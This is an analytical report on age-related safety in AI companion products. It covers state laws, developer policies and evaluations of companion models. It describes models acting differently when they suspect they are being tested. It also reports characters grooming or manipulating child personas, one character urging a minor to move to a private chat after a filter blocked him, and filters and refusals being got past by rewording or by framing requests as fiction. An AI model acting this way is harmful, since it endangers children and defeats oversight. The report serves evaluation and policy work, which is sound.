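Suppose that a model is equally likely to portray a character as an adult or as a minor before it takes any details into account. Her description then gives an adult age, which favours an adult portrayal 20 to 1. It also contains four youthful cues, in her surroundings, her daily routine, her way of speaking and how other characters treat her. Each favours a youthful portrayal 3 to 1. If the cues are independent, we multiply:

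odds of an adult portrayal = 1 × 20 × (1/3)⁴ = 20/81

The chance of an adult portrayal is 20/(20 + 81), or about 20%.

| Youthful cues beside the adult label | Chance of an adult portrayal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 20% |

A stated age is far stronger than any single cue, but three cues together outweigh it. Repeating the age in every field would add little beyond the first mention.

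The example probably makes labels look too weak. Real cues tend to occur together. If a school setting brings in the routine, the speech and the strict relatives, all four cues may provide little more evidence than one. If a service had 50 adult characters for every youthful one, the same label and cues would leave a 93% chance of an adult portrayal. A model may also treat a stated age as an instruction, which could make the label count for much more than 20 to 1. The calculation therefore shows only that a character with a correct label can still be portrayed as youthful, not how often this happens.

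For the same reason, asking a character her age is a poor test. The model could repeat the stated age and then go on speaking as someone much younger. The portrayal can also change during a conversation while the stated age stays the same, so checking the character's description before publication would miss the change.

### How often descriptions give an age

Most descriptions don't give an age. Kieserman and colleagues analysed 1,468 popular descriptions and found that 344 (23%) gave one. Of those, 21% (about 72) included at least one character aged 13 to 17, and 4% included one under 13. In the random sample, 157 of 1,000 descriptions gave an age, and 28% of those included a character aged 13 to 17. The researchers used a Claude model to extract the ages and checked the results by hand for 149 characters.

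A safeguard that checks only stated ages would not work on the 77% of popular descriptions that give none. Some of the characters without a stated age are obviously adults, such as chief executives and husbands. For others, the greeting can imply an age, as when it describes a shy crush at school, a popular trope on the site.

There is often an innocent reason for including a character under 18. Character.AI admitted users from 13 when the researchers collected these descriptions, and a 14-year-old may well want a classmate to talk to. One description can also contain several characters, so a family comedy with a teenage brother counts toward the 21%. The risk comes from combining such a character with romantic or sexual roleplay, and the 21% doesn't measure how often that happened. Kieserman and colleagues found descriptions that set up intimacy between a minor and an adult, which they classed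 as taboo.

A teenage character can end up in a romance even if the character's description doesn't mention one. If models add unrequested romance to family scenes, as some users complained, they can presumably add it to a scene with a classmate.

### Rules about the user's age

Most new rules for companion products protect young users. The bluntest is Character.AI's decision in late 2025 to end open-ended chats for under-18s. It reduces the harm to minors from characters like Luca, if the company can tell which users are minors. But it doesn't address the characters' ages. A classmate character that a 14-year-old had created for other 14-year-olds became available only to adults, unless somebody took it down.

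California's SB 243, now in force, is the first companion chatbot law with protections tailored to minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a company to tell a minor that the companion is an AI and to suggest a break at least every three hours. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. These duties apply only if the company "knows" that the user is a minor, which gives it a reason not to find out. They also don't cover most romantic roleplay in text.

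A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion that was foreseeably capable of sexually explicit interactions with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025 and promised another bill for the next year, according to a California Assembly analysis.

That bill became SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must either determine each user's age, starting with an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store supplies, or give every user most of the protections meant for children. A company is therefore no longer excused because it doesn't know a user's age.

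Those protections include reasonable measures to stop a companion from expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks, or claiming a special understanding of the child. By default, a child can use the companion for at most an hour per session and two hours a day. A company that sells romantic companions could hardly apply all these rules to adults, so it will have to determine its users' ages. If it then bars children, most of its other duties no longer apply. A ban is therefore much cheaper than building a companion that is safe for teenagers, but the teenagers it excludes may go elsewhere.

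It is also unclear whether the ban on romantic interest applies when an AI character falls for a character played by a 16-year-old. A roleplayer who separates player from character would say it doesn't, because the interest isn't in the child. A cautious company will probably block romance with the child's character as well as with the child.

The main duties start on 1 July 2027. The same act deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, according to GovBuddy, and if the deletion does too, the state may have neither set of protections for six months. Existing companions won't need their first independent audit until 2029, according to the text hosted by CalMatters (2026).

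The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546*, passed in March 2026, applies when a company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor. It lists roleplay of romance between adults and minors among the things to prevent. Oddly, it lists this as an example of statements that would make a reasonable person think they were talking to a human. A lawyer could argue that an obviously fictional romance wouldn't give that impression.

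No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) at the end of November.

A company can also predict a user's age from behaviour, such as the subjects they write about or the times they are active. This catches some minors who lie about their age, but it misses others and wrongly flags some adults. On a service with 18 million adult users, a method that wrongly flagged 5% of adults would flag 900,000 people. They would then have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document, to a company that also holds their intimate conversations. The attempt to sell Character.AI users' private chats is a good reason to be wary of this. An age bracket supplied by the phone reveals much less, but it is still self-declared if it comes from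 a birth date that somebody typed in.

### Rules about the character's age

Model developers' bans on sexual content involving minors go further than these state laws because they apply whoever the user is. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* forbids sexualising minors "in any context, including fiction or roleplay". The rule applies to every company that builds a product on Anthropic's models, and Anthropic limits its own consumer services to adults. Its usage policy (Anthropic, 2026) defines a minor as anyone under 18, whatever the local law.

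OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The blogger thezvi explains in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version prohibited only sexual content involving minors outright. Models could transform other sensitive material if the user had supplied the text, but the rules made no such exception for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI has since revised the document, though it is very unlikely to have relaxed this rule.

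OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes taking extra care with young users in romantic or sexualised roleplay. OpenAI applied these protections to people who said at sign-up that they were under 18, and through parental controls, so the protections also started from a stated age.

| Rule | User's age | Character's age |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, in force | Matters only if the company knows it | No separate rule |
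| SB 1119, main duties from July 2027 | The company must determine it or protect everyone | No separate rule |
| Oregon's SB 1546 | Matters if the company has reason to believe the user is a minor | Covers adult–minor romance, but only for young users |
| Character.AI's limit | Under-18s get no open-ended chats | No change |
| Anthropic's policy | Adults only on its own consumer services | No sexualised minors, for any user |
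| OpenAI's rules | Extra care with users it identifies as minors | No sexual content involving minors, for any user |
| Second Life's rules | Restricts younger teenagers separately | Depends on how the avatar appears |

The two developers' bans on content involving minors matter most for an adult talking to a youthful character, but applying them requires a way to decide who is a minor. A definition in years works for real people and for characters whose portrayal matches their stated age. It doesn't settle the case of a character who is described as 22 but portrayed as a child in every other respect. A company that relied on the stated age could follow its own policy exactly and still produce the content the policy is meant to prevent. Second Life's test of what a reasonable person would think is vaguer, but it covers this case.

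### The costs of judging by portrayal

A simple rule would be to go by the younger of a character's stated age and apparent age. If either is under 18, there would be no romantic or sexual roleplay involving that character, whoever the user is. An adult label would no longer excuse portraying a character as a minor.

Adults can be small, shy, playful or naive, and some live with their parents or speak simply because of a disability. A filter that learned to treat these traits as signs of childhood would wrongly block love stories about some adult characters, and users who share the traits could take that to mean they can't have a love story either. Linden Lab's refusal to judge age by height or build alone is worth copying, and a company should test its filter on adult characters like these before using it.

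Coming-of-age fiction is another difficulty, because first love is one of the oldest subjects in novels and the heroine of *Twilight* is 17. But the developers' bans are on sexual content and don't cover most writing about adolescence. Writing about two teenagers in love is also different from conducting a romance with one of them, which is what a persona product normally offers. A company could let a teenage character have exams, quarrels, friends and even a crush on somebody else in the story, and rule out only romance with the user. A 16-year-old who wanted an innocent first romance with a character of the same age would lose something, but that seems acceptable, especially as California will soon require companies to guard against such romances.

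Judging how a character is portrayed also takes more reading than checking a stated age, because the impression builds up over many messages. A filter therefore has to examine the conversation as well as the character's description. The model already processes this text to write its replies, so automatic checking adds fairly little intrusion. Having staff read the conversations, or keeping a permanent record of which users a filter has flagged, adds much more.

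The company's response to a flag matters more than the filter's accuracy. Suppose one romantic scene in 1,000 really involves a youthful portrayal, and a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 scenes it would flag 95 correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than nine flags in ten would be mistakes. It would be terrible to ban people on that basis, but reasonable to hold back the reply and end the romance, since that would interrupt only about one innocent scene in 100.

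When the model introduced the youthful cues by itself, ending the romance also corrects its mistake without accusing a user who did nothing to invite them. If a user keeps steering adult characters toward such cues, a trained person should review the conversation before the company closes the account, and the user should be able to appeal to someone else. Severe cases may also need a report to the authorities, and shouldn't have to wait for a pattern of behavior.

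## Testing characters with simulated users

A character can seem adult, respectful and calm for ten messages and then change, so testers need whole conversations, and many of them, because replies vary. Few companies could pay people to hold thousands of conversations with each character, and nobody should have to spend the day acting out a crisis with one. Researchers therefore usually have language models play the user in most of these conversations.

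The basic design uses three models. The first plays a user, following a profile and a scenario from the researchers. The second, the model under test, plays the character. It receives the character description and the conversation so far, but not the purpose of the test. The third, the judge, reads the finished conversation and labels it safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the share of conversations the judge labels unsafe.

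### What each model can get wrong

Simulated users tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated customers cooperated too readily, wrote in much the same style and lacked realistic frustration, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated shoppers were least accurate at representing speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Testing Luca, the invented mafia boss, with a simulated wife who never loses patience might never show how he reacts to losing an argument.

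Testers of companions often correct for this by telling the simulated user to push for a particular harm, but the result then depends heavily on how well the simulated user pushes. Liao and colleagues measured this effect while building CompanionEval, the test behind their CompanionSafe results. They kept the same 130 settings and three tested models, and changed only the model that played the user. The overall unsafe rate was 5.1% with GPT-4o mini as the user and 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They chose Gemini for the main test because it produced the most failures, which is sensible for finding weaknesses but makes the published rates a poor estimate of what ordinary users would encounter.

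The model may work out that it is being tested. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected an evaluation, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other experiments in which changing a model's awareness of being tested shifted its behaviour in different directions, and one in which it made little difference.

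CompanionEval hid the target harm from the tested model, but its instructions mentioned a "dialogue simulation" and described the user as a language model. If that had any effect, it probably made the characters look safer than they would be in a product.

Judges also make mistakes, but the better ones agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the kappa between the judge and human annotators was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between annotators. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), which uses real Replika conversations, the kappa between machine and human labels was only 0.59. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many conversations on which the models disagreed.

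A judge can also get the overall rate about right while flagging the wrong conversations. In one of CompanionEval's trials of possible judges, human annotators found 4.7% of conversations unsafe and GPT-4o found 5.5%. But the kappa between them was only 0.11, so they mostly flagged different conversations. Liao and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 5 instead, which had a kappa of 0.79 with the annotators on the same conversations and 0.95 over the whole trial.

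*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that absolute scores varied between judges, but the ranking of models stayed stable. A comparison of two characters by the same judge is therefore more trustworthy than either character's rate on its own.

### CompanionEval

CompanionEval covers 13 categories of harm. Nine of them could occur with any chatbot: sexual misconduct, antisocial behaviour, physical aggression, verbal abuse, hate speech, substance abuse, self-harm, false information and privacy violations. The other four concern the relationship: disregard for the user, control, manipulation and infidelity.

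For each category, Liao and colleagues created 100 simulated users by combining attributes such as age, job, mood and sources of support. GPT-4o then wrote a character to suit each user and a two-sentence scenario that would give the character a chance to misbehave in one specific way. This produced 1,300 settings. Ten models each played every character in four separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, where a turn is one message and one reply. Of the resulting 52,000 conversations, 1.6% ended early because a safety filter stopped the simulated user.

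| Model playing the character | Unsafe, one turn | Unsafe, seven turns | Average over all four lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 3.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2.6% | 18.5% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9.0% | 32.2% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% | 27.3% |
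| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% | 36.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 23.2% | 51.1% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% | 43.2% |
| All ten | 9.8% | 28.1% | 20.7% |

The least safe model failed about 11 times as often as the safest, so choosing a model is probably one of the most important safety decisions a persona company makes.

In 84% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, the unsafe replies began after the first turn, and in 16% they began in the sixth or seventh. Testing only single replies would miss all of these failures. The 84% is probably too high, because it implies that the first reply was unsafe in about 4.6% of all seven-turn conversations, while the rate in one-turn conversations was 9.8%. The judge had to quote evidence for each unsafe label, and the researchers counted the earliest quoted reply as the start of the failure. If the judge sometimes quoted only the most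 blatant reply, some failures would seem to start later than they did. Based on the one-turn rate, about 65% of failures still started after the first reply.

In conversations that were still safe, a character's chance of failing dropped from about 6% per reply in the second and third turns to 3% in the sixth and seventh, most likely because the weaker models had already failed by then.

The rates may also be too low, because the judge looked only for the harm each conversation was meant to test. For example, a character who insulted the user in a conversation about privacy would count as safe.

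Liao and colleagues conclude that harms specific to companions persist even in models that are otherwise safe, but almost all of the difference they measured comes from infidelity. The five safest models had an average unsafe rate of 9.5% in the four relationship categories and 6.4% in the other nine. They averaged 18.6% on infidelity but only about 6.5% across disregard, control and manipulation, close to the rate for the other nine. Infidelity also accounts for over half of the failures of GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall. A character who admits to loving somebody else might hurt the user, or might just be a convincing ex-partner in a story the user wanted, so it is debatable how many of these failures were harmful.

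CompanionEval's results can't separate the effect of a character's archetype from the effects of the user and the scenario. GPT-4o wrote each character to suit one user, and its instructions suggested archetypes such as possessive lovers, protectors, mentors, rivals and dangerous but attractive figures. The archetype therefore changed along with the user and the scenario. If possessive lovers failed more often than mentors, the archetype might be responsible, or GPT-4o might have given possessive lovers to lonely, dependent users who would draw controlling behaviour out of any character.

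### CompanionGuard

Liao and colleagues used the failures to train CompanionGuard, a model that classifies the latest reply in a conversation as safe or unsafe and labels the category of harm. They cut each unsafe conversation off just after the first unsafe reply to make an unsafe example, and one turn earlier to make a safe one. Because the two examples share almost all their text, the model should learn to respond to the unsafe reply rather than the general mood of the scene. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, on 16,846 of these examples and tested it on another 857.

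CompanionGuard was much better at recognising which kind of harm had occurred than Claude Sonnet 5 or existing moderation models. Its macro-F1 was 68.3, compared with 57.2 for Claude Sonnet 5 without special training and 37.4 for the best existing moderation model. F1 combines the share of real cases a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this over the 13 harms and the safe class.

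CompanionGuard is less impressive at the simpler task of separating safe replies from unsafe ones. Its F1 score was 77.5, but a filter that labeled every reply unsafe would have scored 76.2, because 528 of the 857 replies were unsafe. It wrongly flagged 27% of the safe examples and, judging from its other scores, caught about 74% of the unsafe ones. A product that interrupted a quarter of its harmless scenes would soon annoy its users. However, ordinary scenes should be easier to classify, since every safe example in this test was one turn away from becoming unsafe.

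CompanionGuard scored even lower on real conversations, with a macro-F1 of 41.5 on the Replika conversations in *AICompanionBench* and 19.1 on another collection of companion conversations.

### Neutral characters and dark ones

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze tested companion apps directly and avoided characters with an obviously harmful archetype. They built nine simulated users. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, and one held the misogynistic beliefs of the incel community. A clinical psychologist chose the best profile for each from several drafts.

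Each simulated user first made small talk with the app for 40 exchanges, since companion apps may treat a new account differently. The user then went through a series of risky scenarios of up to 15 turns each. Another model checked every user message against the user's profile before it was sent, and returned about a quarter for rewriting.

A GPT-5 judge rated 15.2% of 1,674 Replika replies harmful. The app's usual fault was agreeing warmly with whatever the user said, and it was rarely hostile. Of its replies, 91% were supportive or echoed the user. The share of harmful replies varied greatly by subject. It was zero in the four anxiety scenarios and 62.5% in two of the eating-disorder scenarios.

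Many Character.AI characters have names that describe them as toxic. Juneja and Lomidze avoided these because they could inflate the rate of harmful replies, and chose two popular characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, that they considered neutral. With the same nine simulated users and 25 scenarios, 35.7% of the characters' 1,586 replies were harmful, more than twice Replika's rate.

This baseline is useful because a harmful rate of 36% for a toxic boyfriend couldn't be blamed on the archetype if a neutral boyfriend did just as badly. But two characters are a tiny sample of the site, and they may not be entirely neutral. The girlfriend's name describes her as "arranged", which suggests one of the site's most popular romance tropes. The judge also disagreed with human labels on 13% of 250 Replika replies, so its errors could considerably change a rate as low as 15%.

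*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) had simulated patients talk to four popular Character.AI characters, all of them dark: a possessive demon, the Joker, the manga villain Sukuna and a domineering chief executive. The patients filled in mental-health questionnaires before and after each conversation, and their scores for delusions got worse in more than 90% of cases. Because there was no neutral character for comparison, it isn't clear whether the dark characters caused the change or whether the model playing the patient would score worse after any conversation.

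The chief executive's results also depended heavily on factors other than the archetype, such as the platform's chat style. Depression scores worsened in 8 of his 24 conversations in one style and in all 24 in another.

The crisis study by Liao, Lim and colleagues had the same simulated users talk to three ready-made characters (a friend, a bully and a therapist), but these characters differ in much more than their archetype.

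### Changing one thing at a time

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how to make a cleaner comparison. They tested 18 general chatbots in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers, starting from 106 clinician-written scenarios. When a chatbot set a limit or suggested outside help, the software copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. The copies were identical up to that point, so any later difference came from the teenager's behaviour or from chance.

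When the teenager pushed back against a limit, failure rates for diagnosing mental illness, advising on medication and helping with substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. A prompt that gave the user's age range and explained how to treat a teenager safely reduced the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. Both rates look high partly because Mock and colleagues counted a scenario as a failure if any copy of it failed.

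*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) used the same principle on a smaller scale. It asked models 500 questions with and without wording that suggested a child was asking. With these hints, the answers scored an average of 0.89 points higher on a five-point scale for suitability for children. Both studies varied the user and tested ordinary chatbots, but the method would work just as well for varying a character.

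### A matched test for the archetype

Changing Luca's occupation from mafia boss to dentist isolates the effect of the archetype only if the two descriptions are otherwise identical, including the greeting and the name. The name should probably not be Luca, since an Italian name might suggest the mafia even when the character is a dentist.

A mafia boss also has more power than a dentist, so a police chief would make a useful third version. If the police chief has his wife followed as often as the mafia boss does, the cause may be power rather than organised crime. Testers should write several sets of descriptions like this, because any one set may have its own quirks.

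All the versions then talk to the same simulated users in the same scenarios. The users should have fixed aims for particular turns so that conversations stay comparable. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), such aims lowered the rate at which repeated conversations differed in the objectives they covered, from 18.9% to 6.1%. For Luca, the users should have mundane aims, such as mentioning a colleague or making plans to see a sister, and should not try to provoke jealousy.

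The conversations will still diverge because the user responds to what the character says. To measure the direct effect of the description, testers could copy a partial conversation, as Mock and colleagues did. They would then change only the occupation in the description and compare the next replies.

Before running the test, testers should write down the unspecified traits they will look for. The list for Luca might be having the user followed, reading her messages, discouraging her from seeing friends, and threatening her. None of the descriptions must mention any of these. If testers read the conversations first and then choose what to count, they are likely to find differences that are due only to chance. With 20 independent traits and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

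The list should also include a few harmless signs of the genre, such as mentioning bodyguards, to confirm that the model played a mafia boss. Yi and colleagues found that models often play villains badly, and a character can fade through persona drift. If the mafia boss talks like a dentist throughout, we can't learn anything about the archetype from finding equal numbers of threats.

The judge should not receive the description, because it may see an offer to send a driver as surveillance if the character is a mafia boss but as courtesy if the character is a dentist. The dialogue will often reveal the occupation anyway, so testers could measure the remaining bias by showing the judge the same exchange twice, once with each occupation.

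None of the studies above ran a test like this, although it would need no new technology and far fewer conversations than CompanionEval.

### How many conversations the test needs

Suppose the dentist has the user followed in 10% of conversations and the mafia boss does so in 20%. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the *power* of the test) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none (the *significance level*). The number of conversations needed for each version is then:

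n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.20 and p̄ is their average, 0.15. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The numerator is 1.99 and the denominator is 0.01, so each version needs about 199 conversations.

| Unsafe rates to tell apart | Conversations per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 40% | 32 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
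| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

Qiu and colleagues held 24 conversations for each character, style and disorder. Testers who held that many per version would detect a rise from 10% to 20% only about one time in six.

In practice, 199 is a minimum. A test of five traits should use a stricter significance level for each, such as 1%, which raises the number to 297. An imperfect judge also shrinks the measured difference. If it catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other conversations, true rates of 10% and 20% will appear as 13.5% and 22%. Detecting that smaller gap takes more than 300 conversations per version, even for one trait. The formula also assumes independent conversations, so testers should spread them over many users and scenarios. Repeating one scenario 199 times would only show what happens in that scenario.

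A test with no failures needs similar caution. A character with a true unsafe rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 conversations without a failure (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048), so a test of that size can't rule out a rate of nearly 3% at the usual 95% confidence. On a service with a million conversations a day, that rate would mean almost 30,000 unsafe conversations daily. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and the result would still apply only to people who behave like the simulated users.

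## Testing live persona products

Simulated users can show how a model plays a character, but customers meet that character inside a product, where they sign up with a birth date, find the character through search or a recommendation, may talk to it aloud, and get a notification after they leave. Luca, the invented mafia boss, could pass a test of the model, and the app could still recommend him to a 13-year-old.

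Each part of the product around the model needs its own test:

- Age checks affect which users can reach a character.
- Filters may catch a bad reply from the model, or miss one after a small change of wording.
- Memory can carry a subject or a bad habit into the next conversation.
- A voice can make a character seem younger than the same words would in writing.
- Recommendations affect which of millions of characters most people meet.
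- Parental alerts are supposed to bring in an adult when a child is in danger.

Testers have to use a live persona product as a customer would. Outsiders can do this, but they usually can't read the company's instructions or the character's hidden definition, so they can find failures much more easily than they can explain them.

### Adults posing as children

In 2025 two US advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI this way and published the results in *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*. Adult researchers opened accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They registered the 12-year-old as 13, the youngest age the site accepted, and told each character the child's age within the first five minutes.

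The researchers picked ten characters likely to appeal to each child, all with at least 5,000 previous interactions. They talked to each of the 50 characters for 15 minutes, then continued with the 26 that offered ideas of their own, took up the user's topics and seemed curious about the user. In about 50 hours of conversation, they logged 669 harmful replies, on average one every four and a half minutes.

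| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

All the grooming came from characters with adult personas. The researchers also learned things about the site that testing the model alone could not have shown. The site didn't verify users' ages, and a character the researchers published was available immediately, apparently without review. When the researchers took breaks, many characters sent messages asking them to come back. A filter blocked one message about self-harm and offered a helpline, but a reworded message got through.

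This is strong evidence that the protections for children could fail, since both the account and the conversation gave the child's age. It is much weaker evidence of how often they failed for real children, partly because the categories are broad. Grooming includes excessive praise and cuddling as well as sexual activity, and manipulation includes "mimicking human connection", which nearly every companion character does.

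The choice of characters probably raised the count too. The first round took only 12.5 hours, so about three quarters of the time went to the 26 livelier characters. A character that readily takes up the user's topics is also easier to steer toward harmful content, and the researchers sometimes did this. The totals combine harms that testers proposed with harms that characters introduced. In one chat, a researcher suggested that a homework helper pretend to be a school friend when it texted, so that the child's parents wouldn't worry. The helper agreed, though it refused to buy the child alcohol. In another, a 13-year-old persona mentioned her antidepressants, and a *Star Wars* character brought up skipping them.

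Some of the 50 characters were boyfriends, and one was a stepsister whose name signals seduction, so their creators had more or less requested romance. But Eeyore, the gloomy donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, told a lonely 13-year-old that the only two friends who came to her birthday party had come to mock her. Eeyore's well-known gloom would be harmless in a story about the forest, but here he applied it to what the user presented as her own life. The archetype seems to have supplied the unsafe trait, although the character's creator might have requested it in a hidden definition.

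The test had no comparison group. Character.AI had announced new protections for teenagers in December 2024, and repeating the same conversations from adult accounts would have shown whether the protections made a difference. The two organizations behind the test also campaign on children's safety, and they concluded that only verified adults should use the site. That is a good reason to check how they chose and counted, which other people can do because the full transcripts are published.

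Character.AI told *The Washington Post* that users had created two of the celebrity characters in the test and that it had removed them. Removing them would fix the problem only if the problem lay in those two characters' descriptions. The company later went much further by ending open-ended chats for under-18s, and Giella quotes it calling the change "extraordinary steps". In 2026 it also outlined more monitoring of conversations and better help for users who mention suicide. Minors who give their real age can therefore no longer use the service that ParentsTogether tested, though those who pose as adults may still encounter something like it.

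### Promises of privacy

One of the test conversations is now in the record of Character.AI's bankruptcy case. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that the two groups sent their report to the judge in November 2026. In the conversation, a character called Sea Artist, playing a 21-year-old man, kept pressing the 12-year-old persona for a sexual encounter after she had told him her age. When the platform filtered one of his messages, he urged her to move to a private chat and told her nobody could see them.

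The filter blocked that message, so a test that counted only blocked messages would have recorded a success. Testers need to keep reading after a block because the model can continue the same scene in other ways. The filing makes the conversation easier to find, but the court is deciding who may buy the company's assets, not whether the test was fair.

In a second filing in the case, a coalition of state attorneys general quotes a therapist character that promised to keep everything the user shared "just between you and me". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) traces the promise to testing by two consumer groups. Therapists keep confidences, so the archetype practically includes this promise. But the company discloses that it trains models on users' interactions. The promise is harmful because of how the company uses the data, which no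 one could discover from the model alone.

One of those groups, the Consumer Federation of America (2026), also reported that the guardrails of therapist characters weakened in longer conversations. Two characters eventually supported a user in coming off antidepressants and gave the user personalised plans for doing so.

### A teen companion with adult voices

Common Sense Media tested Grok on the phone app, the website and the @grok account on X, using accounts opened as users aged 13 to 17. App users who said they were under 18 could have only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In extended conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and with their explicit content.

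The change in Good Rudi's voice suggests a problem in the software around the model, though persona drift might explain a change in what he talked about. The app may have mixed up the companions' settings during a long session. A red panda who tells children's stories has no genre association with erotic roleplay. xAI could settle the matter by checking which instructions and which voice the app was using when the change happened. If the app had loaded the wrong ones, training the model to play Good Rudi better would not fix the problem.

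A teenager could also avoid Good Rudi, because the website didn't ask for an age and the app accepted any birth date the user typed. The @grok account followed weaker content rules than the app, so testing one wouldn't have covered the other. Time spent with a companion raised its relationship level. The adult companions also sent notifications inviting users to continue sexual scenarios, which testers would have missed if they stopped when the chat closed.

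In January, Common Sense Media (2026) concluded that Grok is not safe for teenagers. This overall judgement about risk doesn't measure how often Good Rudi changes voice. xAI's terms of service warn that users may meet suggestive dialogue and sexual situations. When users used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, the company blamed their requests and "adversarial hacking". Neither the warning nor the company's response explains why a companion for teenagers would take on an adult companion's voice.

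### Alerts and age checks

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The tests of it are a good example of how to test a companion app, though it isn't one itself. The teen version adds instructions, classifiers, settings and interface features but no new model, so testing the model alone would miss nearly everything that changed.

Common Sense Media's testing arm ran a full set of tests in July and early August. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts after the launch. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts.

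ChatGPT's refusal of explicit sexual roleplay held up. Other protections failed:

- After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought were needed.
- It fell below the Institute's 95% pass mark on three of five severe harms.
- On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating without triggering an alert.
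- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

A company that tested only sexual refusals, which are probably what most parents ask about first, would have given this product a good mark.

OpenAI disputes much of this. It told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that linking a parent's account can take several hours and that much of the alert testing happened too early. It also said that more under-18s were shown hotlines in its own larger-scale data. Its age prediction uses several signals and can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra protection. The age-check dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. OpenAI may be right that one claim to be 13 shouldn't settle a user's age, but waiting for more signals could leave a real 13-year-old with weaker protection for two weeks.

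Another test provides evidence about the dispute over alerts. In October the Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group, created four parent-linked accounts for 13-year-olds and waited at least a day before using them. Brinsa reports that the British and Irish parents got an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents still had no alert at least five days after testing ended. A linking delay of a few hours can't easily explain the missing alerts. But the two quick alerts count against the Youth AI Safety Institute's suggestion that alerts depend on weeks of account history. The test covered only four accounts, so it shows little more than that alerts were unreliable and may have differed by country.

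The same test shows how much a tester's persistence affects the results. The Center judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful. Its researchers then spent up to 20 more minutes following up on each of the 71 safe answers, often presenting the question as homework, research or fiction, and got harmful answers in 49 of those cases. Like results from simulated users told to push for a harm, the total of 98 doesn't measure how often ordinary teenagers would get harmful answers. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the method isn't applied consistently across AI products.

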